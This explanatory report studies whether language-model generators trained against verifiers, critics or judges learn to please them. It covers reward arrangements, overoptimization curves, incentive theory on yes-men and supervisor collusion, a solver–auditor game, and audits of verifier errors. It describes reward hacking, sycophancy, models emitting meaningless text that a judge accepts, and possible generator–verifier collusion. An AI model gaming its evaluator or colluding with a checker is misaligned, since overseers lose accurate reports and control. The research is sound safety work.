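# Do Language-Model Agents Learn to Please the Critics and Verifiers They Are Trained With?

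## How teams of language models are trained and where each member's reward comes from

Language models generate text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have recently applied this method to teams in which one copy of a model (the generator) writes an answer, another (the verifier) checks it, and perhaps a third rewrites it. In many of these teams, one member's score depends on another's judgment. A generator scored by a verifier could learn to solve problems better or to write whatever the verifier accepts, and an observer can't tell which happened from the score alone.

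In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) found that nearly all the representative work dates from the eighteen months before May 2026. The clearest public case from industry is Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in which a trained orchestrator directs up to 100 sub-agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have described products in which many agents work in parallel, but Zhang found no public statement of whether either company trains the coordination itself. Much of the detailed evidence therefore comes from academic experiments on fairly small models.

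### The training loop

The example throughout is a small maths problem, which is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers (the multiples of 15) are counted twice, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A solver that forgets to subtract the overlap gets 53, with working that looks quite plausible.

To learn from such a question, the model writes several answers, with enough randomness that they differ. A scoring rule gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm then raises the probability of the better-scored answers and lowers that of the rest. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that this lets developers optimise complete solutions, whereas ordinary training optimises only the prediction of the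 next token.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model by sampling 16 answers to each question, with 32 questions in each training step. The algorithm adjusts each answer's reward by subtracting the mean reward of its group of 16 and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to the example are 47 and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the adjusted reward is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 answers receive the same reward, the adjusted rewards are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A further term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

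DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for matching known answers or passing test cases, and for correct formatting. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. The *Nature* version of the work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), lists a reliable verifier among the essentials, along with hard questions and enough computing power.

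### One base model, several roles

A single model can play every role in a team. In *SAGE* (2026), a system for maths and programming, four roles share one model and differ only in their instructions: a challenger writes questions, a critic filters them, a planner outlines a solution and a solver carries it out. The roles that matter most in this report are the generator, verifier, refiner and critic. The generator produces an answer, the verifier assesses whether it is correct, often giving reasons, and the refiner uses those reasons to rewrite it. The critic, in a narrower sense than in *SAGE*, argues about an answer in front of a judge, whose verdict sets the reward.

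Developers still have to choose whether the roles share weights. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared using one adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a fixed base model) for all roles with using a separate adapter for each type of role. If the roles share weights, an update that improves the generator's score also alters the verifier, so the two can drift together. Separate adapters keep the updates apart, but both members still start from the same base model and probably with the same blind spots.

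### Four arrangements of the reward

In arrangement (a), a program compares the team's final answer with the known one and rewards every member based on the result. If the generator writes 53, the verifier objects that the multiples of 15 were counted twice, and the refiner correctly writes 47, all three receive a reward. MALT, a system with these three roles, works on this principle. No member's verdict is itself a reward, so approval brings no reward unless it leads to a right answer.

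A shared reward assigns credit poorly, because the generator that wrote 53 receives the same reward as the verifier that caught the mistake. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration (2026)* proposes to address this by estimating how the result would change without one agent's contribution. Zeng and colleagues gave every role the team's result and found that wrong and unfinished outputs were rewarded when they were part of successful attempts. They also found that an evaluator with this reward learns whatever check raises the team's score. In their maths task, the main obstacle was answers that hit the length limit, and the evaluator became good at sending those back. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and separate adapters, it accepted only 73 of 756 unfinished wrong attempts, but it rejected just 2 of 99 finished wrong attempts. The evaluator was hardly judging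 correctness, although no agent had gamed the reward.

Arrangement (b) trains a verifier against ground truth and uses its verdict as part or all of the generator's reward. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners (2026)* shows the basic way to train such a verifier. The model reads a question and a candidate solution, gives a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict matches a correctness label. *V1 (2026)* does the same with pairs of solutions, taking the labels from sources such as test runs of the generated code. Unlike arrangement (b), both papers still score the generator directly against known answers. In arrangement (b), if the verifier overlooks the double counting, the generator receives a reward for the answer 53. The verifier loses reward for the same oversight, so training has some chance of correcting it.

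*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) separates outcome verifiers, which check only the final answer, from process verifiers, which check each step. Labels for single steps are expensive, so many developers label a step correct if a model, continuing from it, reaches the right final answer within a fixed number of tries. A verifier may output a score alone or a written critique. Even a verifier trained on correctness labels can learn to rely on features that only correlate with correct answers in its training data, and V and colleagues note that this leaves room for gaming.

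Some rewards combine a teammate's judgment with an external check. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training (2026)*, one agent searches for evidence and a second writes the answer. The searcher's reward depends on both an external verifier and whether the second agent finds the evidence sufficient. The second agent's approval cannot earn the searcher full credit without the external check.

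Under arrangement (c), the generator's reward depends only on a model's verdict. A judge reads the working that leads to 53 and finds it convincing, and the generator receives its reward without any check against an answer key. The judge may be frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed, or it may train alongside the generator. Developers accept this arrangement because many tasks, such as essays, advice or research plans, have no answer key. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a reward from an AI judge carries over the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases, which training can then exploit.

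Arrangement (d) adds an opponent. A critic tries to show the judge that 53 is wrong, another agent defends it, and the judge's decision determines which agent receives the reward. Debate training is the main example. Developers hope the critic will point out the double counting that a lone judge would miss. Whether the reward depends on the correct answer is still up to the judge. Developers can train the judge on known answers or let it rely only on its own opinion, so an opposing critic can be added to either (b) or (c).

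In these arrangements, ground truth means a correctness label that does not come from a trained judge. Such a label does not guarantee good work. Wang and colleagues observe that a check on the final answer gives full reward to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Rules can also reject correct answers. V and colleagues give the example of a simple matching program that rejects "120 minutes" because the answer key has "2 hours".

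### Gaming and how researchers detect it

Gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that raises the reward without improving the result the reward was meant to track. In Wang and colleagues' notation, r\* is the true objective and r̃ is the proxy, the reward that training actually uses. The difference r\* − r̃ is the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts the model toward outputs that score high on r̃ while r\* gets worse. Sycophancy is one way to exploit the gap, in which the model says what the evaluator favours instead of what is correct. If the judge's comments lean toward 53, a sycophantic generator answers 53 even when it could have produced the correct answer, 47. Padding an answer or using a confident tone can also raise a score, and neither requires the model to agree with anyone.

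In overoptimization, the learned reward keeps rising during training while true quality peaks and then falls. To detect it, researchers need a second measure that is not used in training, usually accuracy on held-out questions with known answers. For example, when DeepSeek-AI trained with a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

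A convenient measure for a judge that accepts or rejects answers is the judge–truth gap, the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. If the judge accepts 80 of 100 answers and 55 are correct, the gap is 25 percentage points. The gap can mislead because false rejections cancel out false acceptances. A judge that accepts ten wrong answers and rejects ten right ones has a gap of zero, so false acceptances should be counted separately. *Countdown-Code (2026)*, a testbed for gaming in programming tasks, similarly records the true reward separately from the training reward and counts how many of the solutions that pass the visible tests are cheats.

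Falling accuracy alone is weak evidence of gaming. Zeng and colleagues saw accuracy decline late in training with no learned judge in the reward; when several instances of a role updated one adapter, it drifted and its outputs became more random. The sign of gaming is that reward and accuracy diverge. This is harder to interpret when the verifier trains alongside the generator, because the same score can mean different things at step 100 and step 1,000. If the verifier becomes more lenient, the reward rises even when the generator's work is unchanged. Measuring progress on fixed questions with known answers, or with a fixed outside judge, avoids that problem.

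### Where the overoptimization curve comes from

The standard measurement of this pattern comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

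They optimised in two ways: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Under both, the gold score rose, peaked and fell as optimisation against the proxy went on. Simple formulas fit the curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score was

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
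- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n case the peak comes at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has vanished. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models were more robust to overoptimisation, with β shrinking smoothly as they grew. More comparison data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion, which surprised the researchers, though they tried only those two sizes. Penalising KL divergence stopped optimisation earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

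Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) re-examined the effect of data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best attainable gain grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by only about 40%. Plain log M fitted some of their data almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the data clearly rule out growth proportional to M. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, without training the language model itself. These results suggest that extra labels make a judge safer to optimise against, but slowly.

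The curves are limited evidence about learning to please, because the gold score also falls under best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged and simply selects answers that the proxy overrates. Gao and colleagues separate several causes. Random error in the proxy makes the true gain smaller than the proxy predicts, but under their simple noise model it would not turn the gain into a loss. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, for which a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. A model could also actively manipulate the evaluator. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, but warned that their formulas might break down once models became capable of it.

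Their proxies also stayed fixed while the language model adapted. They derived an extra gain of βd log k for the case where developers retrain the reward model k times on fresh labels, but they relied on simplifying assumptions and did not measure the gain. The result suggests why the source of the labels matters in co-training. A verifier that keeps receiving correctness labels gets new information about the generator's latest ways of fooling it, while one trained only on another model's opinions may not.

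### Iterated amplification

The idea of improving a model through a team of its own copies predates the current experiments. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification to provide a training signal for tasks too large for a person to perform or judge, such as designing a transit system. A human expert breaks a question into subquestions, has copies of a model X answer them, and combines the results. X then learns to imitate the team's answers. Each later round uses copies of the improved X, so the team can handle somewhat harder questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the method as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human answering questions with access to M.

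Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path in a graph, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. X learned to solve them almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of labelled examples.

Jointly trained teams only partly resemble this. Both divide labour among copies, and sometimes both aim to work without an answer key. But in the 2018 experiments X learned by imitation, and no copy was rewarded for another copy's approval. Christiano and colleagues counted that as an advantage over human organisations, since there would be no "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences" to manage. A generator rewarded according to a verifier's verdict does have such an incentive. Christiano and colleagues also expected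 that in many important applications developers would learn a reward function from the team and train X to maximise it, which would reintroduce a learned judge.

Approval-seeking that began in one round of such a loop would spread to later rounds. Suppose a generator has learned that its verifier accepts confident working that ends in 53. The team then outputs 53 with confident working, the model that imitates the team copies both, and copies of that model form the next team. Ordinary errors already spread through the loop. In the toy experiments, the team was slightly less accurate at each further level of decomposition because it needed several correct subanswers at once. A habit trained to pass the verifier should spread more reliably than a random error, since the verifier is what would have to catch it. This is an inference from the structure of the loop, and the 2018 experiments could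 not have tested it because they had no verdict-based reward. The 2020 overview discusses a version in which Amp(M) also inspects M whenever the model to be imitated changes. The human inspector relies on M for help, so a flaw in M would also be present in that help.

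## What incentive theory predicts when one agent is paid by another's judgment

Economists first studied this problem in firms. A boss who can't measure a worker's output has to pay for what looks good. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that workers then conform to their supervisor's opinion.

### Why workers agree with the boss

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* summarises the model. A boss needs an estimate of some number X. A worker can get a noisy signal S of X, and more effort makes the signal less noisy. The boss already has a rougher estimate, B, and wants the worker to make the effort. If nobody will ever learn more about X, the boss can base pay only on how close the worker's report comes to B.

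This works well enough while the worker has no idea what B is. The worker's best guess of B is then the best guess of X, so reporting it honestly earns the most. Effort also raises expected pay, because a more precise signal is closer to B on average. The incentive to be honest weakens once the worker has some hint of the boss's view. Suppose the boss tried the counting problem, forgot the overlap and got 53. A worker who correctly finds 47 but has heard the boss's figure earns more by reporting something near 53.

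The pay that motivates effort also creates the pressure to conform. Prendergast showed that firms may do best to give up incentive contracts, losing some effort to keep reports honest. Conformity reduces efficiency even when workers are indifferent to risk, and it tends to centralise decisions.

Arrangement (c), where a language model's verdict is the whole reward, closely matches this economic model. Training also supplies the hint about the boss's view, because over thousands of scored answers the updates favour whatever this particular judge accepts. The firm's remedy of a flat salary transfers less well. A worker on a flat salary may still do honest work, but a generator that gets the same reward for every answer learns nothing. Developers can weaken the judge's influence only if they have something else to train on, such as known answers to some of the questions.

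Adding a second judge to score the first doesn't obviously help. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) studies firms whose supervisors give biased evaluations. Such firms make pay less sensitive to performance and hand out rewards by bureaucratic procedure. The paper argues that these indirect methods are likely to be the best response, because monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can create yes-men. A verifier rewarded for agreeing with a second verifier likewise has an incentive to report what it expects the second one to say.

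### Supervisors who side with the worker

In the yes-men model, the supervisor is honest but poorly informed. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that became a standard 1986 article, instead looks at supervisors who know the truth and hide it. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner sees the pieces arrive but can't tell which are faulty. A supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty, but can always report too few.

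If the owner can observe every payment in the firm, the owner can solve the problem by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, which removes any reason to lie, and paying the worker less when the report shows more faults. But the worker then gains from a lenient report. If the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two do better by reporting few faults and splitting the gain. In this example, the supervisor is then useless to the owner, whatever the wage. The owner can recover some information by tying the supervisor's pay to an observable outcome that correlates with true quality, if one exists.

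The secret reward is rarely money. Tirole's examples include workers who don't make trouble for a foreman who covers for them. These arrangements are easier to sustain in long relationships, so Tirole suggests rotating supervisors, hiring independent auditors and replacing discretion with fixed rules. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added a case in which the worker pays the supervisor not to look at all. The owner can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

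Two language models in training can't pay each other, but a reward rule can take the place of a payment. If developers reward both the generator and the verifier whenever the verifier accepts, updates push both models toward more acceptances. Co-training is also a very long relationship by Tirole's standards, because the same two models interact at every step. The remedy of tying the supervisor's pay to an observable outcome corresponds to the correctness labels in arrangement (b).

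### The solver–auditor game

Neither model explains much about how often a verifier will check. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, approach that question through the economics of crime. In Gary Becker's 1968 account, an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the punishment. Agarwal and colleagues replace the offender with a solver and the police with an auditor. They use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more probable, and they don't assume that a model thinks about punishment.

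Let a be the probability that the solver's answer is aligned, meaning that it does what the developers want, and let c be the probability that the auditor checks it. In the basic game a check always reveals the truth. The solver receives r_A if the answer is aligned or if nobody checks it, and r_M, which may be negative, if a check exposes a misaligned answer. Every misaligned answer also brings an extra gain Ω, whether or not the auditor checks. The solver's expected payoff is then

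- U_S = r_A − (1 − a)·c·(r_A − r_M) + (1 − a)·Ω

Raising a changes this payoff at the rate

- I_S = c·(r_A − r_M) − Ω

which Agarwal and colleagues call the deterrence margin. When it is positive, training makes aligned answers more likely, and when it is negative, less likely.

The auditor receives r_catch for exposing a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for checking an aligned one, and pays r_audit for every check. Its expected payoff and its audit margin are

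- U_A = c·[(1 − a)·r_catch − a·r_fp − r_audit]
- I_A = r_catch − r_audit − a·(r_catch + r_fp)

The audit margin shrinks as a grows. The better the solver behaves, the less there is to catch.

Suppose, for example, that r_A = 1, r_M = −1, Ω = 0.5, r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.2 and r_fp = 0.5. A pure equilibrium would be a pair of fixed strategies, such as "always aligned, never checked", where neither agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. None of the four possible pairs meets this condition.

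| Habits | Who gains by changing | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, unchecked | Solver, by misbehaving | Ω = 0.5 |
| Misaligned, unchecked | Auditor, by checking | r_catch − r_audit = 0.8 |
| Misaligned, checked | Solver, by becoming aligned | r_A − r_M − Ω = 1.5 |
| Aligned, checked | Auditor, by no longer checking | r_audit + r_fp = 0.7 |

Each change leads to the next row, and the last change leads back to the first row. The loop exists whenever all four gains are positive, which in particular requires Ω to lie between zero and r_A − r_M. Agarwal and colleagues call this the interior case. If Ω were zero, "aligned, unchecked" would be stable. If Ω exceeded r_A − r_M, the solver would misbehave even under constant checking.

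The only equilibrium left is a mixed one, where both agents vary their behaviour and both margins are zero:

- c\* = Ω / (r_A − r_M) = 0.5 / 2 = 25%
- a\* = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp) = 0.8 / 1.5 ≈ 53%

The auditor checks a quarter of the answers, and the solver is aligned slightly more than half the time.

### Why a harsher penalty leaves the solver unchanged

Lowering r_M from −1 to −3 doubles the gap r_A − r_M to 4, which halves the auditor's checking rate to 12.5%. The solver stays at 53% because r_M doesn't appear in the formula for a\*.

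At first, the harsher penalty improves the solver's behaviour, because with a quarter of answers checked, a misaligned answer now earns 0.5 on average and an aligned one earns 1. But once more than 53% of the solver's answers are aligned, checking lowers the auditor's expected payoff. The auditor then checks less, until misaligned answers again earn more than aligned ones. The process can only settle where the two earn exactly the same, and the harsher penalty halves the number of checks needed for that. Each agent's equilibrium behaviour depends on the *other* agent's payoffs, because each must act in a way that leaves the other indifferent between its options.

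The outcome is a little worse for the developers, because the share of answers that are misaligned and escape a check rises from 35% (47% × 75%) to 41% (47% × 87.5%). Changing the auditor's payoffs would work better in this model. Doubling r_catch to 2 raises the solver's alignment rate to 72%, and halving the cost of a check raises it to 60%.

Political scientists know this result as the paradox of penalties in inspection games, and Agarwal and colleagues don't present it as a discovery. In laboratory experiments with people, harsher punishment reduces inspection, as the equilibrium predicts, but offenders also respond to it more than predicted.

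### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Gradient training does not guarantee that a pair of models will reach a\* and c\*. If each probability changes in proportion to its margin, then in the example a grows at the rate 2c − 0.5 and c at the rate 0.8 − 1.5a, and the pair circles the equilibrium without getting closer to it. If the solver starts at 70% aligned and the auditor checks 25% of answers, alignment swings between about 37% and 70%, and checking between 11% and 39%. How well the solver appears to behave therefore depends on when it is measured. Agarwal and colleagues cite more general results that common learning rules can cycle and that mixed equilibria do not attract them. They therefore treat the behaviour of the trained models as the evidence, and use the equilibrium mainly to argue that rewards should change during training. Because models learn gradually, well-timed changes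 might hold them near "aligned, unchecked", which no fixed rewards would do.

The gain Ω is a bigger assumption. Agarwal and colleagues justify it by pointing out that training on human preferences can favour persuasive wrong answers over an admission of ignorance. That is plausible, but they did not measure Ω, and c\* is directly proportional to it. Ω also differs somewhat in kind from the other terms. A habit left over from earlier training affects where a model starts, and further training can remove it, while a payoff keeps influencing the model for as long as training lasts. A short period of checking might therefore be enough to end misbehaviour that is only a leftover habit, but the gain is permanent if wrong answers are easier to produce and the judge likes them just as much.

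The basic game also assumes perfect checks. In an extended version, Agarwal and colleagues let a judge settle each check and sometimes get it wrong. The checking rate needed to deter the solver then depends on the difference between the share of misaligned answers the judge condemns and the share of aligned answers it condemns. If a judge condemns 80% of misaligned answers and 20% of aligned ones, the difference is 0.6, and the auditor in the example must send 42% of answers to the judge instead of 25%. With a judge at 60% and 40%, the required rate is 125%, so no amount of checking deters the solver. The game's most useful result for arrangement (c) is probably that, below some level of accuracy, extra scrutiny can't make up for a poor judge.

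A judge that makes mistakes can also create a stable state that the basic game lacks. If the auditor receives its catch reward whenever the judge condemns an answer, it gets the same reward for false condemnations as for true ones. With the 80/20 judge and a catch reward above 3, the auditor gains from checking even when every answer is aligned. The auditor then always checks and the solver stays aligned, but a great deal of the checking is wasted and the judge wrongly condemns many answers.

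### The coding experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach on programming problems, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The solver either writes Python code or abstains. The auditor reads the problem and the code, then either abstains or writes one test that it predicts the code will fail.

A program checks both agents' work against ground truth. It runs the solver's code on the benchmark's own tests to decide whether the solution is correct, and it runs the auditor's test against the same code. Together, the results show whether an objection was a real catch or a false alarm, and whether a bug got through. The auditor can affect the solver's reward, because some reward settings treat a caught bug differently from a missed one, but it cannot make a wrong program count as correct.

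A controller changes the rewards during training. It picks one of eight reward tables, both models train with that table for a while, and the controller then scores the result on held-out problems. A correct solution with no objection scores 1, a caught bug 0.5, abstaining 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed bug −1. Over 80 rounds, the controller more often picks tables that have recently scored well, but it still tries the others.

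The main result is a drop in what Agarwal and colleagues call hallucinations, wrong solutions that the solver submits when it could have abstained. On held-out problems, these fell from 61.9% of all samples to 28.6%. The best of the three baselines, which kept one of the eight tables throughout training, ended at 59.8%, so the relative reduction is 52%. Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 gave 60.8%, and training the solver alone gave 62.2%. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest questions outside the training mixture, the rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for the 0-or-1 rewards, a relative reduction of 32%.

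Much of this gain comes from abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to answer every LiveCodeBench problem, it failed 85% of them, including 99% of those it would have declined. The original model normally answered 85.25% incorrectly. The solver had apparently become no better at contest problems but had learned which ones to decline, which helps anyone who would otherwise run faulty code. However, it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than the model trained on 0-or-1 rewards.

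Simply rewarding abstention doesn't give the same result. A solver trained alone, with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, abstained on 97.5% of the held-out samples and all 400 LiveCodeBench problems.

The baseline with one fixed reward table comes closest to testing the game, because its auditor stopped checking, abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the incentive they had predicted, in which checking earns less reward as correct solutions become more common. That explains the result only partly, since about 60% of held-out samples were still wrong at the end of the run. Another possible cause is the reward table itself. The auditor received no penalty for staying silent about a wrong solution, but it lost 0.15 for a test that missed the bug, 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable output. An auditor that often fails to write a good test therefore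 loses reward by trying, however bad the solver is. The basic game doesn't include this effect, because its checks always succeed.

Once the auditor was silent, the solver had no reason to abstain. Under this table, a wrong solution that the auditor missed earned 0.1, the same as abstaining, and a correct one earned 1, so guessing could raise the solver's reward but not lower it. The auditor's silence therefore affected the solver much as the theory predicts, even if the silence began for a different reason.

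The reason the adaptive run did better is less clear. Some of the controller's tables give a reward of up to 0.55 for abstaining or penalise wrong solutions even when the auditor misses them. These rewards and penalties come straight from the benchmark's tests and would make a solver more cautious even without an auditor. The controller also used all eight tables about equally, between 8 and 11 times each, and its final estimates of their value were nearly identical (0.260 to 0.278). None of the baselines switched tables at random, so the benefit may come from variety rather than from the controller's choices. Each method also had only one full training run, and the error bars reflect variation between problems, not between runs.

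Agarwal and colleagues also ran a test relevant to Tirole's worry about long relationships. They saved eight versions of the solver and eight of the auditor from the adaptive run and tested all 64 pairings. If the solver and auditor had learned to collude, pairs from the same stage of training should have scored worse on the true measure than pairs from different stages. Same-stage pairs averaged 0.173, compared with 0.165 for all pairings. This is reassuring for this setup, but correctness tests backed every reward, so there was little to collude over.

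### Errors that the verifier accepts

In the solver–auditor game, the solver gains by misbehaving. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that errors can spread even without such a gain. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the standard training on automatic checks, using a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The reward is 1 for any accepted answer, so it is the same whether that answer is correct or wrong. Whether the accepted wrong answers take over depends on the model.

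If the verifier accepts a share p of the generator's answers, and a share q of those accepted answers are wrong, then p(1 − q) of all answers are both accepted and correct. If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 40% to 55%, accepted correct answers fall from 30% to 27% of the total, even though the reward rises. This happens whenever the loss from the growing share of errors, p·(dq/dt), exceeds the gain from growing acceptance, (1 − q)·(dp/dt), where t is time.

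To find when q grows, Moya and colleagues sort answers into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected answers (N). For each group, let s be the direction in which a small change to the model's weights most increases the log of the group's probability. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, q grows when

- (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative and reflects how accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how common they already are. The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, can have either sign. It is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. This could happen, for example, if learning to write in the style of a solution favours plausible errors even more than correct work.

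In the counting problem, suppose the verifier accepts both 47 and 53 and rejects everything else, and the model has a separate adjustable score for each of three answers: 47, 53 and a rejected one. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the condition becomes q > ½. Whichever accepted answer is more common at the start gains on the other. If a generator usually fails to account for the overlap, training will make it do so more reliably, even though nothing in the reward favours 53 and the generator has learned nothing about the verifier itself.

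Real models share weights between answers, which moves the threshold. Moya and colleagues simulated small decision problems with different starting values of q. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose at first and later fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. A generator's habits before training may therefore matter as much as the verifier's error rate, and two teams using the same verifier could get quite different results.

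A team cannot determine which case it is in by collecting more data from the same verifier. Moya and colleagues prove this by swapping which accepted answers are correct and which are wrong. The complete record of a training run, including every answer, verdict and gradient, would be the same if 53 accepted answers were correct and 47 wrong, because the verifier accepts both kinds. No method that uses only this record can be guaranteed to detect accepted errors, identify them, or reduce them without risking correct answers. The same limit applies to a penalty for drifting from the original model.

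The proof is about what can be guaranteed, and it allows any labelling of the accepted answers that fits the verdicts. An outside model that can do some arithmetic would reject the labelling in which 53 is right. But that adds a second source of information about correctness, which is only as reliable as the outside model. If that model makes the same mistake as the verifier, the wrong labelling is still not ruled out.

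### What occasional audits correct

Moya and colleagues add that information through audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method computes the direction in weight space that makes the audited errors less likely, then removes any part of it that would change how fast acceptance grows. Total acceptance therefore keeps growing at its old rate, and any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to accepted correct answers. If the correction outweighs the push from the verifier's reward, errors become rarer and correct answers more common.

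They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. When every accepted answer was audited during training, 97.2% were correct. When each accepted answer had a one-in-four chance of being audited, 95.2% were correct.

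A quarter was enough here partly because all the errors were of one kind, so an audit that catches one copied hint pushes the model away from copying in general. The theorem requires the audits to cover every accepted error the model produces. A verifier for essays or research plans presumably has many unrelated weaknesses, and audits that expose padded answers would do little to reduce invented references. The theory also assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer. When the verifier trains too, the errors it accepts change from step to step, and audits from early in training may cover weaknesses that no longer exist.

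Agarwal and colleagues proposed, but did not test, random audits to keep the auditor honest as well. A judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random fraction of the rest, and neither agent knows in advance which of those will be chosen. If the judge finds an error that the auditor let through, both agents lose reward, so the auditor risks a penalty when it doesn't flag an error.

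A fixed review rate can also make harsher penalties effective. Suppose the auditor never flags anything and an accurate judge reviews 10% of answers at random. With the payoffs of the earlier example, the solver's deterrence margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so it misbehaves. Lowering r_M to −5 raises the margin to 0.1 × 6 − 0.5 = +0.1, which is enough to deter it. The harsher penalty works here because the review rate doesn't fall as the solver improves. If the judge misses most of the solver's errors, or the auditor flags correct answers more often than wrong ones, the margin can turn negative again, and a larger penalty can then lower it further.

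## Experiments in which a model's verdict is the only reward

Under arrangement (c), nothing corrects the judge while the generator trains, so incentive theory gives little reason to expect accuracy to rise with reward. Since 2025, several groups have tried this arrangement or a close variant, using known answers or outside evaluators to check what the generator learned. In most of these experiments, reward eventually rose while accuracy stalled or fell, often after a period of real improvement. A few runs showed no sign of gaming.

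A generator that games its judge may have found a quirk, a flaw peculiar to that judge, such as a string of characters that it wrongly accepts. Or it may have found an error that most judges would accept, such as a tidy derivation that leaves out the overlap and ends in 53. A second judge from another developer should catch a quirk, but not an error that both judges miss.

### Separate, frozen judges

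Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a clear case of a quirk in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with a two-stage check. A program compared each answer with the key, and a small language model rechecked any answer the program rejected, so that correct answers in an unusual format could be accepted. This setup is milder than arrangement (c) because the small model was also given the reference answer and only had to decide whether the two answers were equivalent.

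With an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the program alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same judge for the task. Its precision on a fixed test set rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but it did worse in training. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply above the reward that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to the generator's answers. GPT-4o's reward later fell steeply. The generator had learned to output a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, which the fine-tuned judge accepted.

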